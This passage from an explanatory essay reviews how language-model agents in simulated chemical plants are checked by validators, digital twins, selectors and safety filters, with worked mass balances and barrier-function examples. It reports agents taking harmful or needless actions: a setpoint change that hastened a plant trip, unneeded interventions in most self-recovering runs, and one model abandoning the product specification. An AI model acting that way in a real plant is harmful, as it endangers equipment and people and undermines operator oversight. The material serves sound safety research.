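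Nearly every configuration failed in the same seven scenarios, four in which the condenser lost its cooling and three in which the reflux drum leaked, which is why the number seven recurs in the results. A competent agent could prevent the other 11 of the original 18 stops. In eight of those 11, a pump had failed and its standby was available, so a model that reliably starts the standby pump hardly needs a validator. In the seven scenarios where nearly every configuration failed, a validator can only reject bad plans and wait for a good one. The benchmark can therefore show little difference between validators once the model is reasonably good.

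Rejecting bad actions can't explain most of Llama's improvement from 13 stops to seven, which looks like the best evidence for ADMIT. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, unchecked Llama did nothing, so there was no action to reject. With T0–T3 it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the form, or getting feedback on mistakes in it, may have led the model to a usable command. *OperAItor* offers a similar explanation and notes that the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the gates. The ADMIT configurations also used a language model to plan, which the others may not have done.

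The gates' rejections fit this reading. Most were for missing or misordered procedure steps, or for citing evidence that was not in the log. In a separate offline test, a program submitted 20 prepared bad proposals, one for each scenario. The gates blocked 12 of them, of which four tried to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped steps.

### The leaking drum

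One run with GPT-5 nano shows how an agent can make things worse with an ordinary command. In this scenario, the reflux drum starts to leak at 100 kmol an hour. In the comparison run, where nobody intervenes, the drum's low-level interlock stops the plant at about 46 minutes, 36 minutes after the leak begins.

Running without a validator, the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The drum's controller holds the level by adjusting how much product leaves. When the level falls below the setpoint, the controller cuts the product flow, which is the right response to a leak. With the lower setpoint, the controller behaved as if the drum held too much liquid and drew off more product. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, 13 minutes after the leak began.

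A rough mass balance accounts for the difference. Assume that the condenser and the reflux pump keep working at their normal rates. The drum then receives 153 kmol an hour and sends 80 back to the column:

with no product leaving: 153 − 80 − 100 = −27 kmol an hour

with the normal product flow: 153 − 80 − 73 − 100 = −100 kmol an hour

The drum empties almost four times as fast if the product keeps flowing. The actual ratio of the two times is smaller, partly because the controller takes several minutes to close off the product in the first case and the agent takes time to act in the second.

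The command itself showed no sign of danger. The controller exists, its level setpoint may be anywhere from 16 to 40 kmol, and the interlock acts at 10.6 kmol. An agent might choose a lower setpoint to make a low-level alarm seem less urgent. Gates T0 to T3 could also pass the command if the form was correct.

With the digital twin, the agent instead kept the drum from emptying by making changes elsewhere in the plant. It reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column's controller responds to a higher temperature setpoint by sending back less reflux, so more liquid stayed in the drum, enough to last until the leak ended.

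Giving the models more information did not reliably produce this answer. Vyas and Mercangöz tested GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini on six scenarios that nano had failed, and gave both models extra material such as an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. In several trials both models kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining. At best, four of 12 runs avoided a stop.

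Another test shows that a series of mild actions can stop the plant. The hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity, and without an agent the plant would have stopped after about 178 minutes. The unchecked agent and the agent with a judge kept reducing the feed and adjusting the pressure setpoint, and in both runs the plant was still operating when the vent fault ended at about 188 minutes. But the repeated changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The reflux drum ran low, and the plant stopped at about 237 minutes in one run and 246 in the other.

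That scenario ends at about 248 minutes under the benchmark's timing rule, so the run with the judge missed counting as a success by roughly two minutes. Some runs that count as successes may have been heading for a trip when the scenario ended.

### When the condenser loses its cooling

In four scenarios, no single action available to the agent would have kept the plant within its limits. All four involve a condenser that drops to 20% of its normal effectiveness.

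The heat a condenser can remove depends on how far its cooling-water valve is open, on its effectiveness, and on the temperature difference between vapour and water. The valve is normally about 60% open. Opening it fully helps, but at the same temperatures the condenser still manages only

(1.0 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 1.0) = 0.33

or a third of its normal duty. That would condense about 51 kmol of vapour an hour, and the reflux pump alone takes 80 out of the drum. The drum runs low even if no product leaves. When this is the only fault, the plant stops 13 minutes after it begins.

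Vyas and Mercangöz tested the alternatives offline. For each scenario, a program simulated starting standby pumps, changing the feed, venting hydrogen, using emergency cooling, and changing the temperature setpoints at either end of the column. It chose the permitted action with the largest safety margin. In the four cooling-loss scenarios, no action was acceptable, so the program escalated the problem to a person.

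This finding applies only to single actions. The agent is allowed to combine three commands in one plan, and cutting the feed, the heating and the reflux together might reduce the vapour to what the condenser can handle. Nobody has shown whether such a combination works.

If escalation was the right answer in those cases, counting plant stops doesn't measure that. An agent that recognises within a minute that it can't save production and calls for an orderly shutdown scores no better than one that tries four useless setpoints until the interlock acts. In a real plant, the first agent would be far better.

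### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each combination of model, schedule, validator and scenario ran only once. Under repeated decisions, GPT-5 nano's stops fell from nine to five with the digital twin. Suppose the twin prevented four stops and caused no new ones, the most favourable case. If the validator had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. For Llama's drop from 13 to seven, the chance is one in 32. Only the Llama result would be at all surprising as an accident, and only under the same favourable assumption. Differences of one or two stops, including Qwen's extra stop with T0–T3, mean very little.

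A stop in the table may be a trip or a failure to solve the simulator's equations. Vyas and Mercangöz counted both as stops, although they recorded the causes separately.

We can't determine how often an agent should act by comparing the two schedules, because the event-driven runs also used a different diagnosis method and gave the model clearer feedback on rejected plans. Acting less often may still help, since GPT-5 nano without a validator had nine stops under repeated decisions and seven under event-driven ones.

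The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so it contained the true fault regardless of the agent's diagnosis. The rule-based diagnosis used in the event-driven runs ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, so a twin that relied on the top-ranked fault would have simulated the wrong one in the other six. Even with the true fault built in, the twin did not reduce the number of stops for GPT-5 nano, Qwen or Mistral in the event-driven runs.

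Alhazmi's experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process was more realistic because the simulator was not given the true disturbance. It sometimes predicted that an action was safe when the action later contributed to a trip.

The benchmark's sensor fault is also easy to notice. A pressure reading suddenly drops by 1.2 bar, and in a separate test the monitor confirmed the fault within a minute. Slow drift is harder to notice. In a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, a humidity sensor in a simulated timber dryer gradually drifted, and none of the AI agents identified the fault, according to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. The timber was damaged and no alarm sounded. Sensors also drift in chemical plants, although this trial did not simulate one.

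Both people who wrote *OperAItor* also helped write the ADMIT framework, together with two authors from the company Refiant, which is a reason to want an independent comparison. The pair don't seem to have hidden poor results, since they report that with Qwen, T0–T3 did worse than no validator, and they have published the simulator and the records of every run.

### Decision time and the paused clock

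The simulated plant stood still while the agent was thinking. This is a large concession, as the average decision times in the event-driven runs show (in seconds):

| Model | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

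In the fastest scenario, the reflux pump fails and the lowest tray of the column runs short of liquid 414 seconds (6.9 minutes) later. If an alarm started the agent the moment the pump failed, an average decision by Mistral with the digital twin would leave nine seconds to start the standby pump and refill the tray. Qwen with T0–T4 would leave 16 seconds. These are averages over all scenarios, and the agents may decide faster than that on a simple pump failure, but neither configuration would be reliably fast enough.

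In the repeated-decision runs, the agent waited for the statistical monitor instead of an alarm. In a separate test, the monitor took up to two minutes to confirm a failed reflux pump, which would leave less than five minutes to respond. GPT-5 nano with the twin averaged 167 seconds per decision for this fault, so it would probably have had time for one decision but not two.

If the clock kept running during a decision, the readings would also go out of date, as with the real heaters. By the end of a six-minute decision, the plant would no longer be in the state from which the 30-minute simulation started.

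Better hardware would shorten decision times. For GPT-5 nano with the twin, simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, and a faster simulator could cut that considerably. The three open models ran locally, and single calls took 22 to 115 seconds. The published software can already run the plant and the agent at the same time, so someone could repeat the whole experiment without pausing the plant while the agent decides.

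### What stronger models might change

All four models that chose actions in *OperAItor* are small, and no one seems to have published a rerun with the much stronger models now available. GPT-5 mini diagnosed faults better than GPT-5 nano, ranking a true fault first in 18 scenarios compared with 15, but a better diagnosis does not guarantee a better action, as the draining drum showed.

The closest available evidence comes from Alhazmi, whose strongest configuration, Claude Sonnet 5 with high reasoning effort, did equally well with and without a validator. The validator's fixed rules rejected 3 proposals from Sonnet 5 at high effort, 10 from Sonnet 5 at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2. The simulation check rejected nothing in the runs with Sonnet 5 at high effort. Like the Llama result, these findings suggest that a validator matters most for weak models.

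Alhazmi's agent could also consult the simulator before proposing an action, whereas *OperAItor* used the simulator to check plans that the model had already made. Looking ahead can help the model drop a bad idea early, which may be one reason why so few bad proposals reached the later check.

Strong models still intervene when they don't need to. Alhazmi's four configurations intervened in 42 of 60 runs in which the plant would have recovered by itself. Only one of those interventions caused a trip. This is a better result than the one with the hydrogen vent, but the plants, faults and permitted actions differ, so the models may explain only part of the difference.

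Alhazmi also compared language models with a fixed table of rules, a comparison that *OperAItor* lacks. The rules, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical, kept the plant within its limits as often as the best language model did. However, the table identified the cause in only two of the 15 runs where the plant was in danger, while the model identified it in all 15. A correct diagnosis is useful to the people who have to repair the fault.

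The same may be true of much of the acetone plant. A rule that starts the standby pump whenever the running pump fails needs no language model, takes effect at once, and would probably prevent most of the eight stops in which a failed pump was the main problem. In the other three scenarios that most agents handled, the plant takes nearly three hours to trip, which is long enough for an operator to investigate. An agent's help would be worth most with the leaking drum and the failing condenser, but the agents usually failed in those scenarios, whichever check was used.

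## Language models inside a conventional control structure

The agents in *OperAItor* could change any of eight setpoints, so a validator had to check every proposal. Another approach is to give the model a task so small that a wrong answer can do little harm, and leave the rest to control logic that plants already use.

### How a selector settles a conflict

A valve can have only one position, but several controllers may have reasons to move it. Suppose two controllers share the feed valve of the stirred reactor from the earlier examples. One holds the production rate at its target and requests an opening of 60%. The other cuts the feed when the reactor gets too hot, and it requests 35%. A MIN selector passes on the smaller number:

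valve opening = min(60%, 35%) = 35%

The temperature limit automatically takes precedence over production. When the reactor cools, the temperature controller's output rises above 60% and the production controller takes over again. A MAX selector does the same for limits that require a larger opening. Unlike a safety filter, which calculates a replacement command, a selector can only choose among the commands it receives.

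*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) reviews standard industrial techniques, including selectors. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) applies a selector to a valve that feeds oil and gas from a well into a separator. The operator sets the valve, but if the well pressure falls to 170 bar, a pressure controller starts to close it because lower pressures may damage the reservoir. The operator can still close the valve further but cannot open it.

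When limits conflict, the order of the selectors matters. Skogestad's other example is a barn for 80 cows, with one fan that normally runs at 50%. The carbon dioxide (CO₂) level should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. Stale air and heat call for more ventilation, and cold calls for less:

fan speed = max( min(50%, u_cold), u_hot, u_CO₂ )

Each u is the fan speed that one controller calculates. The outermost selector acts last and can override the others, so engineers put the most important limit there. On a cold day with stale air, the CO₂ controller keeps the fan running and the barn drops below 5 °C.

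Split-range control handles the reverse case, where one controller has several valves. The reactor's temperature controller might use the lower half of its output to adjust the cooling water and the upper half to adjust the steam, so that it never heats and cools at the same time. Reyes-Lúa, Zotica and colleagues (2019) explain in *Systematic design of split range controllers* that the main purpose of split-range control is to extend the range of conditions in which a plant can operate steadily. A variant called split-parallel control uses separate controllers with slightly different setpoints. If the barn also had a heater, the fan would slow down to hold 5 °C, and the heater would start only if the temperature fell to 4 °C.

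### One agent for each controller

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, assign a language-model agent to each feedback loop in such a chain. Each agent's context contains the variable it controls, the setpoint, the loop's priority and the type of selector. An orchestrator resolves conflicts between the agents. The idea is that general-purpose models do poorly on specialised work partly because their task is hard to limit, and control theory already divides a plant into small tasks.

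They tested this on the ventilation of a dairy barn, in a four-day scenario that mixed the seasons. The agents ran Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, offline on a consumer graphics card. The agents worked at five-minute intervals, for a total of 1,152 decision times.

Nogueira and Skogestad emphasise an auditable record as their control result. It pairs each trajectory with an explanation written the way an operator would write it. This could help in investigating an incident, but a good explanation is not evidence that the system controlled the process well.

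Ordinary controllers can already run a barn like this without a language model. Skogestad simulated the version with a heater and two emergency limits as the outdoor temperature fell to −40 °C, and standard controllers gave up the less important limits in the intended order. At −20 °C outside, the heater was at full power and the fan had slowed to 24%, which held the barn at 0 °C and let CO₂ rise to about 1,500 ppm. At −40 °C, CO₂ reached its emergency limit of 3,000 ppm, so the fan could slow no further and the barn cooled to −6.4 °C.

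### What the selector guarantees

Nogueira and Skogestad claim that the orchestrator resolves every conflict between constraints deterministically, "regardless of the LLM output". With fixed selectors this is true, but it covers less than it seems to. Suppose agents replace both controllers on the reactor's feed valve, and the correct requests are still 60% and 35%:

| Production agent requests | Temperature agent requests | Valve opening | Effect |
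|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 35% | Correct |
| 100% (wrong) | 35% | 35% | None |
| 10% (wrong) | 35% | 10% | Lost production |
| 60% | 90% (wrong) | 60% | Too much feed in a hot reactor |

The selector works correctly in every row, but in the last row it still lets in too much feed because the temperature agent, the only one responsible for the temperature limit, did not request a smaller opening. The selector can therefore contain dangerous errors by the production agent but not by the temperature agent. A cautious engineer would use an ordinary control loop for temperature and use language models only in loops whose errors the selectors can contain.

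Nogueira and Skogestad tested two orchestrators, a fixed chain of rules and a slower one based on Anthropic's language model Claude. The guarantee cannot hold in the same form for Claude because its output is sampled. If Claude selects which request reaches the fan, it may select the wrong one. If it only adjusts setpoints from a layer above a fixed chain of selectors, the chain still resolves every conflict. However, the chain would enforce a mistaken CO₂ limit of 10,000 ppm as reliably as the correct one.

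### From a barn to a chemical plant

The selector logic carries over directly to chemical plants because it comes from the process industries. The five-minute interval is harder to transfer. In Skogestad's model, the barn's temperature and CO₂ level respond to the fan with time constants of about six minutes. Delaying the measurements by one minute made almost no difference, and a three-minute delay caused only minor oscillations. A command that stays in force for five minutes is two and a half minutes old on average, so a barn can probably tolerate an agent this slow.

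An agent that acts every five minutes would be far too slow for the pressure controllers in the separator example, which have time constants of 20 to 40 seconds. In the ten minutes or so before the T2 explosion, it would have made about two decisions. It would suit slower variables better, such as the level in a large tank.

Chemical plants also have more limits to reconcile. A larger version of the separator has seven limits. Reducing the feed eventually satisfies them all, so it needs only MIN selectors and no ranking of the limits. Where limits conflict, a selector scheme ties each one to a single valve. Skogestad acknowledges that this can make a problem look unsolvable when a controller that coordinates several valves could solve it, and that rules for more complicated cases are lacking.

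Switching between controllers can also cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth. Skogestad points to more than 60 years of industrial experience showing that well-designed selectors switch smoothly, but that experience comes from controllers that follow a fixed formula. A language model's request may jump from one decision to the next even when the readings barely change. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which surveys ways of governing AI agents, criticises work based on control theory for not explaining what happens when controlled agents interact. The barn's agents interact even without exchanging messages, because every change in fan speed affects both temperature and CO₂.

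### Tuning a controller instead of replacing it

A language model can also have a narrower role, adjusting the three constants, called gains, of a PID controller that still moves the valve. A water-tank experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) provides some evidence for this arrangement. The language model failed to regulate the process when it controlled it directly. When it instead adjusted the controller's gains, the response improved under normal conditions, but the adjustments became irregular when a measurement kept drifting. Direct control can work, however, as Vyas and Mercangöz showed with their real heaters.

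Too high a proportional gain makes the process overshoot its setpoint, and too high an integral gain makes it oscillate. The derivative gain damps the response but also amplifies measurement noise. Tuning is hardest when the process has a long dead time, the delay before a change has any visible effect, because the controller keeps making corrections before its earlier corrections have taken effect.

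Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, had language models retune 200 badly tuned controllers in simulation. The prompt contains the current gains, the dead time, the preferred style of control, and eight measures of the response, such as overshoot and settling time. Fixed rules add a diagnosis in words, such as "insufficient damping", and the first prompt also includes ten worked examples. The model returns only three numbers.

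A simulation then tests the proposed gains. The process must settle within 5% of the setpoint, overshoot it by less than 15%, and end with an error below 1%. If the gains fail, the model receives the results and proposes new ones, up to eight attempts in all.

Shou and colleagues also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, first on 40,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good proposals. Any proposal that fails a stability test receives the lowest possible reward, however good its other scores are. For the simpler of the two process types, the test approximates the dead time and reduces the loop to a cubic equation:

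a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ = 0

The coefficients depend on the gains and the process. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, disturbances die out if all four coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ is greater than a₃a₀. For one of the test processes, the starting gains give 301 for a₂a₁ and 69 for a₃a₀, so the loop is stable, although it overshoots by 45%. If a model tripled the integral gain, the products would be 80 and 206, and the oscillations would grow. A separate test uses the exact dead time to calculate the phase margin, which is the additional lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

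These stability tests are used to train the small model but not to check its answers afterwards. Shou and colleagues recommend that a plant keep both an analytical check and a closed-loop test for any gains a language model proposes.

| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 15.5% | 15.5% |
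| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after reinforcement learning | 94% | 95% |

Training on this one task mattered more than model size. The untrained small model never benefited from feedback because it kept repeating its first answer. In 25 of its 31 successes, it copied the gains from the worked examples. Reinforcement learning made the trained model more cautious, and the accumulated error increased in 125 of the 200 cases.

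The standard tuning rule, internal model control (IMC), had the lowest accumulated error in all four cases that Shou and colleagues report in detail. IMC calculates the controller's gains from a model of the process. The fully trained small language model's errors were 10% to 14% larger than IMC's, and DeepSeek's were 7% to 85% larger.

The comparison favours IMC because the rule used the exact process model, which the language models were not given. In a plant, engineers would have to estimate that model. They would also need a process model for the simulation and stability tests, and if they had a good one, they could simply use the IMC formula. Without a model, they could only test the gains on the live process, which would be risky and slow. Each simulated response covered 4,000 seconds, so eight attempts would take almost nine hours.

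A language model might be most useful between these extremes, where a rough process model is good enough to reject dangerous gains but not to calculate the best ones. The benchmark did not test this, and Shou and colleagues say it does not show that the method is ready for a plant. The method still needs testing with valve limits, measurement noise and errors in the process model.

Engineers can also limit each gain to a fixed range, which takes no simulation to enforce. *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor* (2025) describes this approach on a real motor, where one agent decides whether the controller needs tuning and another changes the gains within a safe range. Someone still has to choose the range, and a combination of gains that are each within range may still make the control loop unstable.

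### What a narrow role gives up

Giving a language model a narrow role limits the damage only if the model is suited to that role. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model set the target purities at the top and bottom of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Model predictive control (MPC), which uses a process model to plan its moves, controlled the column to meet those targets. When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the accumulated error was at most about 36% of the error with MPC alone. When it had to hold steady against disturbances, the error was about ten times larger than with MPC alone. A different language model was also poor at rejecting disturbances, but its runs did not confirm the advantage in reaching new targets.

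Even with only two numbers to set, the model sometimes abandoned the product specification. In one test it did so in six of ten runs, and adding a line to the prompt reduced that number to zero. Rosenthal also ran each proposal through a 30-minute simulation and blocked those that broke any of nine limits. Of 590 blocked or corrected proposals, 534 arose where the specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even an agent that met the specification had no margin for error. Engineers therefore have to choose the targets and limits together.

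A narrow role also removes much of the reason for using a language model, which was to deal with situations nobody had described in advance. In *OperAItor*, the plan that kept the leaking reflux drum from emptying relied on changes elsewhere in the plant, which an agent responsible only for the drum's level could not have requested. The fault-recovery agents described earlier can make such plans, but each plan then needs checking. In the narrowest roles, the model does work that PID, MPC and tuning formulas already do faster and often better.

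A selector also protects only the variables that its designer included. In the reactor that accumulates unreacted feed as it cools, the temperature controller would not reduce the feed, so a temperature selector would let it continue. Engineers could add a selector for unreacted feed only if they could measure or estimate it. Selectors also need accurate instruments. If the reactor's thermometer reads 20 degrees low, the temperature controller will keep outputting a large opening even when the reactor is too hot, and the MIN selector will pass on the production controller's 60%.

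## Correcting unsafe actions with a safety filter

Selectors and the validators in *OperAItor* can pass or block a command, but they can't change it. A safety filter works out which actions would keep the plant in its safety envelope and applies the one closest to the agent's proposal. If the proposal is already safe, the filter applies it unchanged.

The filter's calculation does not depend on who or what proposed the action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* for reinforcement learning, but they point out that it could also overrule a student driver. Keeping a system safe is generally easier than running it well, because the filter needs to find only one acceptable way to continue, not the best one.

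### Limiting how fast the plant approaches a limit

Suppose a tank holds 20 kmol of liquid, and its pump runs dry if the contents fall below 12. (All figures for this tank are assumed.) Liquid flows in at 150 kmol an hour, and an agent chooses the outflow every six minutes, or 0.1 hours:

contents(next) = contents(now) + 0.1 × (150 − outflow)

The agent's proposed outflow of 200 would leave 15 kmol after one step, which is still above the limit, but only 10 kmol after a second step at the same rate.

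A control barrier function, written h, measures how far the plant is from its limit. Here h is the contents minus 12, so it is 8 at the start, zero at the limit and negative below it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that the plant may use up in one step. With γ = 0.3, h must be at least 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 after the step, so the tank must still hold 17.6 kmol:

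20 + 0.1 × (150 − outflow) ≥ 17.6

This gives a maximum outflow of 174. The filter therefore replaces the agent's 200 with 174. If the agent keeps asking for 200, the maximum falls at every step:

| Step | Contents at the start | h | Highest outflow allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 kmol | 8.0 | 174 kmol/h |
| 2 | 17.6 kmol | 5.6 | 167 kmol/h |
| 3 | 15.9 kmol | 3.9 | 162 kmol/h |
| 4 | 14.7 kmol | 2.7 | 158 kmol/h |

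The outflow approaches the inflow, and the contents approach 12 kmol without falling below it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that the limit holds. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, which can't be negative if the plant starts inside its limits.

A smaller γ keeps the plant further from the limit, according to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026). In the tank's first step, γ = 0.1 would allow an outflow of 158, while γ = 1 would allow 230 and let the tank reach its limit in six minutes.

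### Inside the limits but beyond recovery

The proof holds only if the plant can always carry out an action that meets the condition. Suppose the outlet valve is slow and can reduce the outflow by at most 10 kmol an hour per step. With γ = 1, the filter would allow the agent's outflow of 200, leaving 15 kmol in the tank after the first step. The condition would then require an outflow of 180 or less, but the valve could reduce it only to 190. The contents would fall to 11 kmol, below the limit. No valve setting could have prevented this once the tank reached 15 kmol, even though it was still 3 kmol above the limit.

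With γ = 0.3, the same valve is fast enough because the outflow only has to fall from 174 to 167 in the next step and by less after that. The value of γ therefore has to suit the equipment.

The reactor from the earlier examples has the same problem. It was heating by one degree a minute, and cutting the feed took four minutes to stop the rise. If the operator cuts the feed at 167 °C, the reactor still reaches its trip temperature of 170 °C. A reactor that is steady at 167 °C is in no such trouble. A barrier function for this reactor has to include the rate as well as the temperature, for example

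h = 170 − temperature − 4 × (degrees gained per minute)

This gives +3 for the steady reactor and −1 for the one that is heating up. Even −1 is optimistic, since a runaway reaction speeds up during those four minutes.

A set of states is control-invariant if, from any state in it, the available valves and pumps can keep the plant in the set indefinitely. The safety envelope that a filter enforces must be control-invariant, and it is usually smaller than the range between the alarm limits. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding a valid h for such a set, more than using it, as the main challenge. Finding h takes a few lines of arithmetic for one tank but is a research problem for a distillation column, where dozens of trays affect one another.

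Process delays add another difficulty. Opening the reactor's water valve cools the jacket first and the reactor later, so a condition on the reactor temperature one second ahead may not restrict the valve at all. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such cases need an extended, "high-order" barrier function.

### Planning a way back

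Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter does not need a formula for every recoverable state. At each step, it searches for a complete plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe:

minimise ‖u_proposed − u₀‖

subject to, for each step i from 0 to n − 1:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)

xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U

and at the end of the plan:

xₙ ∈ S

Here x₀ is the current state of the plant, and f is a model that predicts the next state from state x and action u. X contains the permitted states, and U contains the actions that the equipment can carry out. S is the terminal safe set, which contains states where a simple, known controller can hold the plant indefinitely. Engineers can often use a region around a stable operating point as S. The objective includes only the first action because the later actions are planned only to show that the plant can still reach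 S.

For the tank with the slow valve, S could contain all states with at least 12 kmol in the tank and an outflow no higher than the inflow. No plan that starts with an outflow of 200 reaches S without crossing the limit. The closest start that works is 185:

| Step | Outflow | Contents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 kmol/h | 16.5 kmol |
| 2 | 175 kmol/h | 14.0 kmol |
| 3 | 165 kmol/h | 12.5 kmol |
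| 4 | 155 kmol/h | 12.0 kmol |
| 5 | 150 kmol/h | 12.0 kmol |

The filter applies the value of 185, measures the tank again and repeats the search. If it finds no new plan of full length, it looks for a shorter one. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan is always a valid shorter plan. When the plan runs out, the plant is in S and the simple controller takes over.

This filter interferes less than the barrier condition with γ = 0.3, which allowed only 174, but its plan takes the tank exactly to the limit, leaving no margin.

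Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting by more than five degrees. With the filter, a learning program succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, and never exceeded the limit. The program did exceed it when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the program's data improved the model, which suggests that errors in the model had caused some of the earlier interventions.

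### When the model is wrong

Both filters for the tank assume an inflow of 150. Suppose a leak in the supply pipe cuts the real inflow to 120, and nobody has updated the model. The barrier filter still allows an outflow of 174, and the contents fall to

20 + 0.1 × (120 − 174) = 14.6 kmol

instead of the promised 17.6. The filter then starts again from the correct measurement of 14.6 and makes the same mistake about the inflow. It allows an outflow of about 158, and the contents fall to 10.8 kmol, below the limit. Twelve minutes have passed since the first command.

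A smaller γ doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.1, the tank crosses its limit one step later, but the filter then responds so weakly that the tank runs empty within an hour.

The predictive filter does no better. After one step at 185, the tank with the slow valve holds 13.5 kmol instead of 16.5. The valve can then get down only to 175, which would leave 11 kmol even with the assumed inflow of 150. The filter can't find a new safe plan, and the rest of its old one no longer works. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second calculation that treats the limits as soft, so it always has an answer, and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This would help with a tank that can run low for a few minutes, but would be much less useful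 for a reactor that has already run away.

Engineers can instead design the filter for the leak from the start. With an inflow of 120 in the barrier condition,

20 + 0.1 × (120 − outflow) ≥ 17.6

and the maximum outflow is 144. The first step then turns out as follows:

| Inflow assumed in the filter | Outflow allowed | Contents without a leak | Contents with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kmol/h | 174 kmol/h | 17.6 kmol | 14.6 kmol |
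| 120 kmol/h | 144 kmol/h | 20.6 kmol | 17.6 kmol |

The cautious filter keeps the tank within its safe limits in both cases. When there is no leak, however, it reduces production at first, because the agent may draw off only 144 kmol an hour while 150 flows in. The tank slowly fills until it holds 22 kmol, at which point the filter permits an outflow of 150 again. The lost production is therefore temporary, but the tank has to keep 10 kmol in reserve for as long as the plant runs. A tank with a high limit below 22 kmol would have no room for this reserve, and the filter would still fail if a leak exceeded 30 kmol an hour.

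Wabersich and Zeilinger build a similar margin into their predictive filter. Because errors accumulate over a plan, the filter tightens the limits more for later steps. At step i it reduces them by the fraction

εᵢ = ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ, which is below 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. A smaller ρ means faster correction and a smaller total margin. The pendulum test used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which gives a reduction of 38% by the last of 20 steps.

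In their main theorem, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every such margin, the filter can tolerate model error up to some size. If the error stays below that size and a plan exists at the start, the system remains within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. The theorem does not give the tolerable error as a number. They suggest finding it by running many simulations and lowering the assumed error until all of them stay within the tightened limits. The guarantee for a real plant would therefore depend partly on how well those simulations covered what can go wrong there.

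How much a margin costs depends on the process. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, simulated the continuous production of an antibody. The share of one sugar pattern on the protein had to be at least 35%, and 35% was also the most profitable value, so every disturbance in the wrong direction spoiled some product. They compared the average economic loss:

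| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 1.43 |
| Controller with a predictive filter, no margin | 1.06 |
| Controller with a predictive filter and a margin of 0.1 | 1.28 |

The margin of 0.1 ended all violations, but it kept the process so far from its best operating point that the plant lost more money than with no margin. Wang and colleagues therefore use software that adjusts the margin during production by trying small changes and comparing the costs. In their full simulated case study, this reduced the average cost of violations by more than 60% compared with having no filter. The approach is sensible for product quality, where a violation means a rejected batch. It is unsuitable for preventing a runaway reaction, because trying a margin that is too small could cause one.

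In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a filter that needs no plant model. They set its parameters by reinforcement learning but keep the mathematical form of a small optimisation problem, so they can formally certify its safety after training. In numerical tests, the filter was safer than a conventional predictive filter, changed the commands less and took less computing time. They have not yet shown these advantages on anything like a chemical plant.

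All of these filters need a correct starting state. If the tank's level instrument sticks at 20 kmol, the original barrier filter keeps allowing an outflow of 174, and the tank crosses its limit after 20 minutes even though the inflow model is right. A filter that reads the same instruments and moves the same valves as the basic control system would not count as an independent protection layer in LOPA.

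### What the closest safe action can do to a plan

A filter that makes the smallest possible change to an unsafe action can leave the plant at an operating point that no one chose. If the agent keeps outputting 200, the barrier filter holds the tank just above 12 kmol indefinitely, which is the worst point in the permitted range if anything else goes wrong. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes such unwanted resting points as a general problem. Adding a filter to a stable controller can also make the system cycle endlessly or drift away. The paper's method reduces these effects by tuning the controller and the filter together, which is possible for a linear controller but not for a language model that a plant rents from another company.

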